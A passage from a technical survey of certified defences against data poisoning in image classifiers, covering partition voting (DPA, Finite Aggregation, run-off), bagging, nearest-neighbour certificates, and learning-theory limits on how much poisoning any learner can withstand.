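Gao and colleagues measured the robustness of k-NN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. The number of examples an attacker had to replace or add rose almost in proportion to k. Removing examples was a much weaker attack, presumably because the next neighbour to enter the vote usually has the same label. With a large k, accuracy was still around 80% after 100 replacements aimed at each test picture, though accuracy without poisoning was slightly lower than with a smaller k. This k had to be above 200,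 because 100 replacements turn even a unanimous vote of 200 into a tie.

### One network for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into parts that don't overlap, trains a neural network on each part, and returns the label that gets the most votes from these networks. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part. In the experiments, the rule adds up the picture's pixel values, divides the sum by the number of parts, and uses the remainder to choose the part.

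The rule that assigns each picture to a part must depend only on that picture. If it assigned pictures in order, inserting one could shift all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that a part without poisons always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the pictures in each part and fix the random seed.

The certificate follows directly. Say that $n_1$ networks vote for the leading label and $n_2$ for the runner-up. An inserted picture goes into one part and affects one network, which at worst switches from the leader to the runner-up. After $r$ insertions, the leader still has at least $n_1 - r$ votes and the runner-up at most $n_2 + r$. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

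$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - u}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $u$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 150 of 250 networks vote "airplane", 40 vote "frog" and 60 vote for other classes. Fifty inserted poisons can at worst change the vote to 100 against 90, so they cannot change the label. The certificate is 55, or 54 if "frog" would win a tie. It holds whatever the poisons look like and however they are labelled, so it covers watermarks of any opacity. Replacing a picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The certificate is therefore only 27 against an attacker who replaces pictures.

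The developer can calculate the certificate from a training set that already contains poisons. If the certificate is 55 and the attacker inserted at most 55 pictures, the networks' vote would have produced the same label without those pictures.

The disadvantage is that each network sees very little data. The certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so protection against 50 poisons requires at least 100 parts, which leaves each network no more than 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. Levine and Feizi found the following:

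| Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Inserted or deleted pictures tolerated by half the test set | Training time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.5 minutes |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 0.3 minutes |

With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half the test pictures even without poisons, so it can't certify half of them as correct. On MNIST, where a model can learn a good deal from a few dozen examples, 1,200 parts gave 95.9% accuracy, and the vote on half the test pictures tolerated 448 changes.

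### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Bagging, an older method, trains each voter on a random sample of the training set. A poison can end up in several samples, but if there are few poisons, most samples contain none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a certificate for this. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that a network trained on a random sample of $m$ pictures chooses the leading label and the runner-up. Leaving out tiny rounding terms, $r$ pictures inserted into a training set of $N$ can't change the prediction if

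$$\left(1 + \frac{r}{N}\right)^m < 1 + p_1 - p_2$$

With 50,000 pictures, samples of 200 and the same vote shares as before, 60% and 16%, the certificate covers 91 insertions, compared with 55 for DPA. It is larger because an attacker who only inserts pictures can't choose which samples they enter. Some inserted pictures reach networks that already vote "frog", where they don't help the attacker. DPA's certificate has to allow for every poison reaching a network where it does the most harm. The certificate covers 62 replacements, compared with 27 for DPA.

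These numbers are based on the exact probabilities, which the developer can only estimate. With 1,000 networks and an error rate of 0.1%, the gap the developer can rely on would shrink from 44 to about 34 percentage points, and the certificate would shrink to around 70 insertions.

DPA has nevertheless done better in experiments on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that DPA certified more than 46% of test pictures as correct against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively. The formulas don't explain this difference, so the cause is probably the estimation or the way the networks were trained. The figures for random samples also cover a somewhat broader range of attacks.

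Jia and colleagues got much better results on the easier MNIST data, certifying 91.1% of test pictures against 100 poisons. They also found that starting from pretrained networks improved the certificates significantly. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the random draw with a fixed rule that limits how many voters any one picture can reach.

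### Getting more out of the votes

The 2022 paper's own method, Finite Aggregation, lets the parts overlap. In one version, it divides CIFAR-10 into 4,000 small buckets and sends each bucket to 16 of 4,000 networks, so each network still trains on about 200 pictures. A poison reaches 16 networks, but the developer knows which ones and how they vote. If nine of them vote "airplane", three "frog" and four something else, the poison can reduce airplane's lead over frog by at most 2 × 9 + 4 = 22 votes. Under the ordinary count, the developer would have to allow for 32.

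*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round to the vote, in which every network chooses whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. This round also counts the preferences of networks that voted for neither class in the first. In the example with 250 networks, 60 voted for neither "airplane" nor "frog". If 45 of them prefer "airplane", the result is 195 to 55, and overturning it takes about 70 poisons instead of the 55 needed under DPA. An attacker might also interfere with the first round, for example by getting a stronger opponent than "frog" into the run-off, so the certificate is the smallest number of poisons that any of these attacks would need.

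The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each method certified as correct, using 250 parts or the equivalent:

| Method | Networks | 10 poisons | 20 poisons | 40 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 20.5% |
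| DPA with 16 networks per part and run-off | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 25.5% | 19.8% |

Against 50 inserted poisons, the number used in the original watermarking attack, the best of these methods certifies about one test picture in five. The other pictures aren't necessarily vulnerable, but an attacker who has a choice of targets would look for one among them. Training 250 networks took about three hours on one graphics card, and training 4,000 took about 47 hours. The run-off needs no extra training.

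Rezaei and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 47.6% against 20 poisons, for 50 parts with 32 networks each. With 16 networks per part, the figure was 27.5%. It is hard to see why doubling the number of networks would help so much, since it made almost no difference with 250 parts or on a dataset of traffic signs. In any case, a learner with 50 parts can never certify a prediction against 50 poisons.

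Better training on small datasets helps more reliably. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, gave DPA's networks stronger data augmentation and trained them for longer. The networks then needed half as many CIFAR-10 pictures to reach the same accuracy, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts. DPA tolerated about twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 at a similar certified accuracy, and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

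### What voting costs on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as they split the training data into more parts, since a network that learns from less data can be smaller. Training 16 of these networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large network. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures took up to eight times as long, about two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

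The loss of accuracy was much more serious. The single network classified 52.5% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 35.9% for three voters and 18.3% for 16. Even a unanimous vote of 16 can't be certified against more than eight poisons.

Voting can still help when there are more poisons than the certificate covers, because one poison often isn't enough to change a network's vote. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor attack, adding a black square and a false label to some training pictures. With 32 poisons and a large square, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against the single network and 22.5% against 16 voters. With 128 poisons, the rates were 95.0% and 83.5%.

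They attribute the protection to "poisoning overfitting", meaning that some attacks become less effective when the training set shrinks and the share of poisons stays the same. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, feature collision became less effective under these conditions, but the convex polytope attack became more effective. Voting might therefore protect against feature collision well beyond what its certificate guarantees, but less well against convex polytope poisons.

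Watermarked poisons would also be spread thinly. If 50 of them fall at random into 250 parts, they reach about 45 networks, and most of those networks get only one. A single colliding poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network. However, an attacker who knows the rule that assigns images to parts could adjust a few pixels to collect several poisons in the same part. The certificate allows for any placement, but the extra protection from spreading the poisons out might be lost. Wang and Feizi propose a rule that multiplies each pixel value by a random number before adding up the results, which makes this harder, at least as long as the attacker doesn't know the random numbers.

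### The role of features

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that simple neighbour votes can beat both bagging and DPA. One of their classifiers takes a vote among all training pictures within a fixed distance of the test picture. On MNIST with 1,000 poisons, its certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's. They explain that a modified picture can corrupt two of DPA's networks but only one neighbour's vote.

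Part of this lead came from certifying test pictures jointly. An attacker with a limited budget may be able to flip either of two predictions but not both, so at least one will be correct. Joint certification raised the guaranteed accuracy by 15.1 points with 1,000 poisons. It doesn't help protect one particular picture, because a targeted attacker can use the whole budget on it.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the success of neighbour votes on CIFAR-10 to the features those classifiers used. The classifiers compared pictures by the directions of their edges, using hand-designed features that need no training. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's voters the same features, DPA tolerated about as many poisons as k-NN did. The features therefore seem to matter more than the kind of vote. Jia and colleagues' own results also support this. With features from CLIP, a network pretrained on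 pictures and captions, the certified accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 rose by 43 points at 500 poisons.

A variant of DPA that defends only against changed labels shows how large the benefit might be. Levine and Feizi first learned features from all the CIFAR-10 training pictures without using their labels, and then trained a linear classifier on each part using its labels. With 250 parts, the vote was 90.3% accurate, and for half the test pictures it was guaranteed to withstand 124 false labels. Ordinary DPA with 250 parts was 55.7% accurate, and the guarantee for half the test pictures covered only five changes to the training set. The variant assumes the pictures themselves are trustworthy, so its certificate doesn't cover watermarking.

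But a developer could use features from a network that someone else has trained on clean pictures. Each poison could then affect only the final layers trained on one part of the data, so DPA's general certificate would apply again. It would probably be much larger than for networks trained from random weights. One colliding poison can be enough to fool a single classifier with frozen features, but with voting it would change only one vote. The certificate would not cover poisons in the pretraining data.

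### Results from 2026

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe voting over separate parts as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning, and cite *Run-Off Election* as an example. Their method improves the certificates against false labels. DPA assumes that one false label can change a network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many false labels each network can withstand, and then find the combination of votes that an attacker could change with the fewest false labels.

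On CIFAR-10, ten voters tolerated 219 false labels for half of the correctly classified test pictures, while 1,000 voters tolerated 173. A single classifier trained on all the data could certify some predictions against up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether splitting the data makes a classifier more robust or only makes its robustness easier to prove.

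Their certificates don't cover watermarked poisons, which have correct labels and altered pixels. The certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description. A similar method for altered images might avoid most of the accuracy loss that DPA suffers from splitting the data.

Two other papers apply voting to new kinds of data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats the choice of each token in a generated text as a separate classification. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides a network of linked items so that every link and label belongs to exactly one part.

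### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to it, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 150. The training examples with the same results then vote on the label. If the tests were fixed, the certificate would again be a count of votes. But the tests also depend on the training data, and when two are almost equally useful, one poisoned example can change which one the tree uses, so that a different group of training examples votes on the target's label.

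A proof therefore has to cover every question that training might select when the data contains poisons. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented a proof method for decision trees in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2020).

Poisons with faint watermarks may not get a vote here either. At the question about 150, for example, a poison with a brightness of 130 takes the same branch as the frog, while a target with a brightness of 200 takes the other. The poison would still affect the choice of questions during training.

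### Neural networks and nearest neighbours on MNIST

Gao and colleagues also compared k-NN with logistic regression, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and AlexNet on MNIST. To attack each classifier on a test picture, they added b copies of that picture to the training set, all labelled with the class that the classifier considered second most likely.

The networks were the most accurate classifiers without poisoning, but they were typically less robust. K-NN with a large k stayed highly accurate under attack, though with some loss of accuracy when there was no attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models learn the false label more easily because they fit their training data more closely. K-NN is robust because b copies of the target have at most b of the k votes, not because it is simple. With k = 1, a single copy would decide the vote.

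The comparison may understate how vulnerable neural networks are relative to k-NN. Copies of the target are about the strongest pictures an attacker can add against k-NN, because nothing can be closer to the target. Nobody knows the strongest attack on a neural network, so other poisons might do even more damage to one.

Gao and colleagues then tried two common ways to prevent a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout ignores a random selection of values during training, and L2 regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. Both made the small fully connected network more accurate when the training data wasn't poisoned, but under attack it did worse than the same network without them. The stability bound for linear classifiers with such a penalty doesn't apply to this network, so the result doesn't contradict it.

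In watermarking terms, these poisons are overlays with 100% opacity and a false label. The ranking may not hold for faint overlays with correct labels, which are weaker against both kinds of classifier. If k-NN compares pixels, a poison with 30% opacity may never be close enough to the target to vote. A network may also learn little from this poison, because it may already classify it as a frog. Optimised pixel changes make the poisons more effective against the network but hardly move them in pixel space, so k-NN would probably keep its advantage on MNIST. On photographs, k-NN needs good features to be accurate, and an attacker who knows those features can use the collision algorithm to place every poison close enough to the target to vote.

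## How much poisoning any learner can withstand

The certificates for private learners and for voting each apply to one way of training. Learning theorists have also looked for limits that apply to every possible learner. Most of these limits concern the worst possible data, and real photographs may be much easier to protect.

### Learning with an attacker

The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution, then chooses a classifier from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. The class is PAC-learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some finite number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. The same number must be enough for every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly.

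The number of training examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of classifiers is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so linear classifiers with two features have d = 3. With 2,048 features, d is 2,049. Without poisoning, reaching an error of ε takes roughly d/ε examples.

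Gao and colleagues add an attacker who sees the training set and the target, then replaces up to b of the N training examples. They measure the share of test points that the attacker could make the learner misclassify if each were the target in turn. The attacker can use different poisons for each target, so this share can be close to 100% even if every poisoned classifier labels nearly all other points correctly.

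### A vanishing share and a fixed share

Every PAC-learnable class remains learnable if the number of poisons, b, is a vanishing share of the N training examples, for example if b grows only as fast as $\sqrt{N}$. When the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices, the proof is short. The learner trains on a random sample of $\sqrt{N/b}$ examples, which contains a poison with probability at most $\sqrt{b/N}$. With 100 poisons among a million examples, the sample has 100 examples and at most a 1% chance of containing a poison. As N grows, the sample gets larger and its chance of containing a poison falls toward zero.

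This method is useless for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, because with 50 poisons among 50,000 pictures, the learner would train on only about 32 pictures. The method is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows which pictures the learner will sample and can poison exactly those. Against this attacker, Gao and colleagues use a vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, though a vote among linear classifiers is generally not a linear classifier itself.

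If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, collecting more data no longer solves the problem. Gao and colleagues prove this for half-spaces, which are linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. In one example, the data lie on two horizontal circles of radius 1, at heights 1 and −1. Points on the upper circle are positive and points on the lower one are negative, so the horizontal plane halfway between them classifies every point correctly.

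The target is a point on the upper circle. The attacker flips the labels of the training points on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A plane through the origin, tilted by just over 45 degrees, separates exactly these two arcs from the rest of the circles and so fits all the new labels. With a budget of 1%, each arc can cover 2.4 degrees, and together they contain about 0.67% of the training points.

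The learner can't distinguish this training set from a clean one for which the tilted plane is correct. A learner that finds the correct plane when given enough clean data will therefore find the tilted one here and misclassify the target. A learner that isn't restricted to linear classifiers might label the exact middle of the arc differently from the rest, so the attacker shifts the arc by a random amount.

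The tilted plane is wrong about only 0.67% of all points, but the attacker can choose the arc to suit almost any target. So a targeted attacker can do much more than one who wants to raise the overall error. Gao and colleagues point out that a learner facing the second kind of attacker can keep its error within a constant multiple of the poisoned share.

Two circles are a contrived dataset. If the points are instead spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, and the attacker replaces a share η of a large enough training set, Gao and colleagues prove that a learner can protect at least this share of test points:

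$$1 - 2\sqrt{2\pi}\;\eta\sqrt{D}$$

With 2,048 dimensions and 0.1% of the data poisoned, this is about 77%. The guarantee weakens in higher dimensions because most of the sphere's surface lies close to any plane through its centre, where a small tilt of the plane is enough to change a point's label.

### The best possible error when some classifier fits

The circle theorem covers only learners whose error would fall towards zero with enough clean data. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner which never gets that accurate can do much better. If some classifier in the class fits the clean data perfectly and N is at least 1/η, the best achievable error on the worst distribution is proportional to ηd. Their proofs give

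$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac{1}{100}\right\} \ \le\ \text{error}\ \le\ 42\,\eta d$$

If 0.1% of the training data is poisoned, as in the original watermarking attack, the lowest worst-case error that any learner can achieve for linear classifiers with two features is between 0.009% and 12.6%. With 2,048 features, the lower bound is 1% and the upper bound is above 100%, so the upper bound guarantees nothing.

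The upper bound comes from another voting learner, which trains each voter on only about 1/(7η) examples, or 143 if η is 0.1%. Collecting more data adds voters but doesn't make any of them more accurate, so the learner's error need not fall to zero even on clean data. This is why the result doesn't contradict the circle theorem.

The lower bound relies on rare examples. Suppose d is 11 and the attacker can change 100 of 10,000 training examples. The class can label some set of 11 points in every possible way, so the label of one point can't be inferred from the labels of the other ten. Let ten of these points be rare, each making up 0.5% of the data, or about 50 training examples. The attacker can relabel every copy of the rare point being targeted, and the learner can then do no better than guess its label. The rare points make up 5% of the test examples and a guess is wrong half the time,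 so the error is at least about 2.5%.

This attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices, and the voting learner needs no randomness. So when some classifier fits perfectly, hidden randomness can improve the rate by at most a constant factor.

The formula is of little use for neural networks. A two-class network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 pictures has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so with 0.1% poisons, ηd is at least 50. Networks may still be possible to defend, because the lower bound is for the worst distribution rather than for photographs.

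### When no classifier fits

In agnostic learning, the class may contain no perfect classifier, so the learner aims to do almost as well as the best one in the class. The excess error is the learner's error rate minus that of the best classifier.

Deterministic learners, which make no random choices, do badly against targeted poisoning. Suppose a learner must predict the toss of a fair coin from a record of 10,000 earlier tosses. The record will usually contain between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 entries can usually switch the majority. A learner that predicts the majority is then almost always wrong, whereas guessing would be wrong only half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force it to make at least about twice as many errors as the best classifier.

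*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren et al., 2025) shows that randomness solves this problem. In the coin example, the learner could pick 100 of the recorded tosses at random and predict the majority result. On average, the attacker has changed only one of those tosses, so the chance of a wrong prediction rises from 50% to about 58%.

For a finite class of classifiers, the paper's learner uses the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, picking classifier h with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. The poisons can change each L(h) by at most η, and so the probability of picking h by at most a factor of $e^{2t\eta}$. With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.1%, the paper's formula sets t at about 83, and the factor is at most 1.18. The learner is still much more likely to pick an accurate classifier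 than an inaccurate one. A classifier whose training error is five percentage points above the best classifier's is only 1.6% as likely to be picked as the best.

They prove that the best achievable excess error on the worst distribution is proportional to $\min\{\sqrt{d\eta},\,1\}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With constants, and for small enough dη and large enough N, the bounds are

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\eta}}{36} \ \le\ \text{excess error}\ \le\ 36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log\frac{e}{d\eta}$$

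With two features, 0.1% poisons and 50,000 examples, the lower bound on the excess error is 0.15%, about 16 times the lower bound for data that some classifier fits perfectly. The upper bound exceeds 100% unless dη is below about 0.000004, which for two features allows around one poison in 750,000 examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales with the number of poisons than for estimating its size. Cutting the number of poisons to a hundredth reduces the achievable excess error only to about a tenth, whereas it would fall to a hundredth if some classifier fitted the data perfectly.

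The learner's randomness doesn't have to be secret. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomised learner into one that does as well when the attacker sees its random choices as the original does when the attacker can't. The new learner draws a number r between 0 and 1, and returns "positive" if r is at most the probability that the original learner would have done so. Suppose the target is negative and the worst permitted poisons raise the chance of a "positive" from 20% to 30%. The attacker can then get a "positive" only if r is at most 0.3, which has a 30% chance of happening whether or not the attacker knows r. With the original learner, different poisons might have worked for different random choices, so an attacker who knew those choices could have succeeded more often.

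### Correctly labelled poisons

These attackers can use false labels, whereas the attacker that Blum and colleagues study can add only correctly labelled examples. It can add any number of them and knows the clean training set. These poisons can't raise the overall error much if the learner fits its training data perfectly, because the learner still has to fit all the clean examples.

A single target is harder to protect, and for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no learner can do it reliably. In the proof for three dimensions, all the clean examples are positive and lie on a circle drawn on a sphere. The attacker adds negative examples from a second circle that touches the first at the target. Their labels are correct, because the true boundary separates them from the first circle. The training data then contains one positive and one negative circle, with nothing to indicate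 which was there originally, so the learner gets the target wrong half the time.

Protection is possible when there is a margin, or gap, between the classes, but it can require a very large number of clean training examples. One method divides the space into small regions and gives each point the label of a training example in the same region. With the margin of 1/8 that Blum and colleagues use in their lower bounds, the number of regions in ten dimensions is at most $16^{10}$, or about a trillion. No method can entirely avoid exponential growth in the number of examples needed as the number of dimensions increases. In 2,048 dimensions, their lower bound implies that even the best learner could need more than 900,000 clean examples to keep the share of vulnerable test points at 5%.

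Forcing the attacker to use correct labels hardly helps in the worst case. If the attacker can add only t correctly labelled examples, about dt/ε training examples are enough to keep the vulnerable share below ε, and for some classes no learner can manage with substantially fewer. With N training examples, ε is therefore about dt/N, the same ηd as in Hanneke and colleagues' result.

Watermarked images fit this model fairly well, since the attacker only adds images, and their labels are correct unless the opacity is high. Blum and colleagues also assume that some classifier in the class is perfect, because it is otherwise unclear what a clean label is. If that assumption holds, their guarantees against t poisons cover watermarks too. Their impossibility results are less relevant, because those results require an attacker who can place points anywhere, while a watermarking attacker has to stay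 close to real frog images.

### Learners that abstain

A learner can also abstain when its prediction is uncertain. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) proposes learners that return a label together with a share η. The label is guaranteed to be correct, not just stable, if the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the data and the true classifier belongs to the learner's hypothesis class.

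For each possible label of the target, the learner finds the fewest training errors that any classifier in the class can make while assigning that label. Suppose that with 10,000 examples, the best classifier that labels the target an airplane makes 20 errors, and the best one that labels it a frog makes 150. The true classifier can make errors only on corrupted examples. If at most 149 examples are corrupted, the true classifier can't label the target a frog, so "airplane" must be correct. If both labels require the same number of errors, the learner abstains.

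Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can be confident about more points than theirs. For linear classifiers and points spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball, their learner is confident about more than 80% of the points when 1% of the data is poisoned and there is enough data. An attacker may still be able to make it abstain on the rest, which could itself be harmful in a spam filter or a security camera.

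The calculation is also difficult. With two features and 1,000 training points, a straight line can divide the points in just under a million ways, so a computer could try them all. With thousands of features, there are far too many ways to try. The 2025 paper *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that a closely related problem, finding how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction, is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Good approximations, or fast methods for well-behaved data, may still exist. Balcan and colleagues give a fast method for linear classifiers on a broad family of distributions, against an attacker who can't choose which examples to corrupt.

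Very flexible classifiers pose a different problem. If two of them fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the target, the learner has to abstain. For a neural network that can fit almost anything, this would happen almost always. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2025) therefore add a measure of how complex, or unnatural, a classifier is. The guarantee then holds only if the true classifier's complexity is below a stated level.

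For points on a line, one measure of a classifier's complexity is how many times its label changes between positive and negative. Suppose the training points at 1 to 10 are positive, those at 11 to 20 are negative, and the target is at 5.5. A classifier with one change fits all of these points and labels the target positive. If at most two training points are poisons, the true classifier must fit the rest, so the target must be positive unless the true classifier has at least three changes. But for photographs, it is hard to say by which measure of complexity the true classifier would be simple.

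### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang and colleagues suggest that a single number might describe how much poisoning a task can tolerate. This number, n, is how many clean examples the most efficient learner needs to predict a given target accurately. Their lethal dose conjecture is that no learner with N training examples can withstand more than N/n poisons, up to a constant factor. They state it for each target separately because some are easier to learn than others. For instance, a handwritten 1 usually takes fewer examples to recognise than an 8.

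The conjecture agrees with the rate that Hanneke and colleagues proved. Without poisoning, a learner needs about n = d/ε examples to reach an error of ε. With poisoning, it can keep its error near ε if the poisoned share of the examples is about ε/d, or 1/n.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several special cases. In one, called instance memorisation, every input has its own label, and knowing one label doesn't help to predict another. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 50,000 training examples. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples before it is likely to have seen the target, which appears about 50 times in the full training set. An attacker who relabels those 50 copies, or 0.1% of the data, leaves any learner, however good, without reliable evidence of the target's label.

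At the other extreme, the learner already has perfect features that sort the inputs into k groups, and only has to learn each group's label. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker needs on the order of N/k poisons. For ten classes and 50,000 examples, the attacker needs thousands of poisons instead of dozens.

In their more general argument, two possible versions of the truth differ on a share s of examples. A learner needs on the order of 1/s examples to tell them apart, and an attacker needs to change about sN of the N training examples to make them indistinguishable. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for every task.

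The conjecture's attacker can insert and delete examples with any labels, so a watermarking attacker may need a much larger dose. In the extreme case, instance memorisation, an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples can't do any harm, because the correct label for one input gives no information about any other. A watermark can work only because a network applies what it learns about one picture to others.
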